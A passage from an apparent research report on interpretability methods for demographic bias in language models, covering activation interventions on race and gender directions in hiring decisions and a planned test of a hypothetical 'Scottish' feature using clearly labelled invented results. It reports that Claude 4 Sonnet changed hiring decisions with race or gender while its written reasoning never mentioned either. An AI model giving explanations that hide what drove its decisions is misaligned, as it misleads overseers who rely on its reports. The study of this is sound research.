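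The differences consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. In the older word vectors, European American names were closer to pleasant words, so someone who knew only that association would have predicted the wrong direction. Removing the diversity-related phrases from one company's description didn't change the result much.

The models' explanations did not show that race or gender affected their decisions. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the indicated race or gender changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned either. Reading a model's explanation therefore cannot replace changing its activations to test whether it uses an association.

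Karvonen and Marks could make such changes only in four open models. For each layer, they averaged the activations for two groups, such as Black and white people, on an older set of artificial examples. The difference between the averages, rescaled so that highly variable entries didn't dominate, gave a direction u. They then moved every activation to the midpoint between the groups:

a′ = a − (a·u − b)u

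Here b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along u. If the averages are 6 and 2, b is 4, and every activation is set to 4 along u. Ordinary ablation would set it to 0, which may be far from the values the network normally processes. In early experiments, ordinary ablation left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

After the change, the differences between groups were typically below 1% and always below 2.5%. Small differences alone would not be conclusive, since a model that rejected everyone would also show no difference between groups. But in settings without bias, the average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8%. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell slightly for Mistral Small 24B (0.1 points), Gemma 2 27B (0.5) and Gemma 3 27B (1.1), and noticeably for Gemma 3 12B (3.7).

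The most convincing result comes from résumés without names that listed membership of an alumni group from either a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a mostly white university, such as Georgetown. The models favoured candidates from the Black colleges, and the same intervention largely removed the difference, even though its directions came from unrelated examples. The models therefore probably inferred race from the college and used it in their decisions, since prestige or region alone would not explain why intervening on a direction for race had this effect.

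These directions represent race and gender, not an association between a group and a trait. Removing the race direction stops a model from treating candidates differently by race, whether the difference came from an association between race and competence, a correction for discrimination or something else. Karvonen and Marks were trying to make decisions fair, so they didn't need to know the cause, but a claim that the model uses a stereotype depends on it.

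Other interventions have transferred less well. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) used university admissions decisions to find a race representation in a small Gemma model. Intervening on it in hiring decisions lowered their bias score from 7.28 to 2.67. In Llama 3.2, the same method did not meaningfully reduce bias in new settings. They concluded that race representations are specific to the decision task. The models in Karvonen and Marks' study are several times larger, which might explain why their directions worked more widely, but neither study compared the two methods on the same models.

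### What a claim about the Inverness cluster would need

Suppose researchers find a feature that is active on "Inverness", "Fiona", "glen" and "heather", and claim that it causes a model to set stories about Fiona in the Highlands. They should first write down a prediction that specifies the feature, the steering strength, the prompts and the effect size that would count as success. Otherwise, they can try many features and strengths and report whichever combination works.

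The table shows invented results for one such test, with the name Ingrid as a comparison.

| Intervention | Fiona stories set in the Highlands | Ingrid stories set in the Highlands | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 5% | 35 points |
| Remove the Scottish feature | 12% | 4% | 8 points |
| Remove a matched random feature (average) | 38% | 5% | 33 points |

Removing the Scottish feature reduces the difference by 27 points, while removing a random feature reduces it by 2. The random features have to come from the same layer, be active about as often and as strongly on these stories, and change the activations by about as much when removed. A feature that is inactive on every prompt would be a useless control, because removing it would do nothing. Suppose the researchers test 99 matched features and the Scottish feature has a larger effect than all of them. If it were no different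 from the others, the probability of this result would be 1 in 100.

The effect should also be specific to the association. After the ablation, the model should still write fluent stories, name Edinburgh as Scotland's capital and set a story about someone called Siobhán in Ireland. If it can no longer answer any question about Scotland, the feature represents Scotland in general, and the link between Fiona and the Highlands is one of many things that depend on it. Irish and English names are especially important to test because places in the British Isles share features in at least some models.

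The researchers should then repeat the experiment with another dictionary. The two sets of Llama SAEs in Tumurchuluun and colleagues' study show how much the results can change when only the SAE changes. Deng and colleagues also tried their translation task with transcoders, sparse networks trained to imitate a feed-forward network. The transcoders succeeded in about 27% of cases, far less often than the SAEs. Researchers can also run a simple check without a dictionary. They subtract the average activation for other names from the average for Scottish names, then remove the resulting direction instead of the SAE feature. If the effect appears only with one SAE, the claim should be limited to that SAE's feature.

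These results would show that the model uses something very like the feature, but not how it does so. To find out how, the researchers have to trace a path from the name to the setting. In the hypothesis from the start of this report, early layers add "Scottish" at the name, and attention later carries this to the point where the model chooses a place. Edge attribution patching can suggest which connections to test by estimating the effect of each connection between two parts of the network, such as the output of an early feed-forward network and the input of a later attention head.

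*Dissecting Bias in LLMs* (2025) used this method on GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Llama-2 and concluded that demographic and gender bias is mostly located in certain connections and layers. This seems to contradict the finding that removing single features has almost no effect on stereotypes, but both could be true because one connection can carry many features.

To test the candidate connections, the researchers can copy the activation at "Fiona" into the Ingrid story. Suppose this raises the share of Highland settings from 5% to 35%. They then repeat the copying while holding the later attention step at its original Ingrid value. If the share rises only to 10%, the attention step accounts for 25 of the 30 points, and the other 5 reach the output by another route. If the share still rises to 35%, the proposed path is wrong, even though the feature passed every earlier test.
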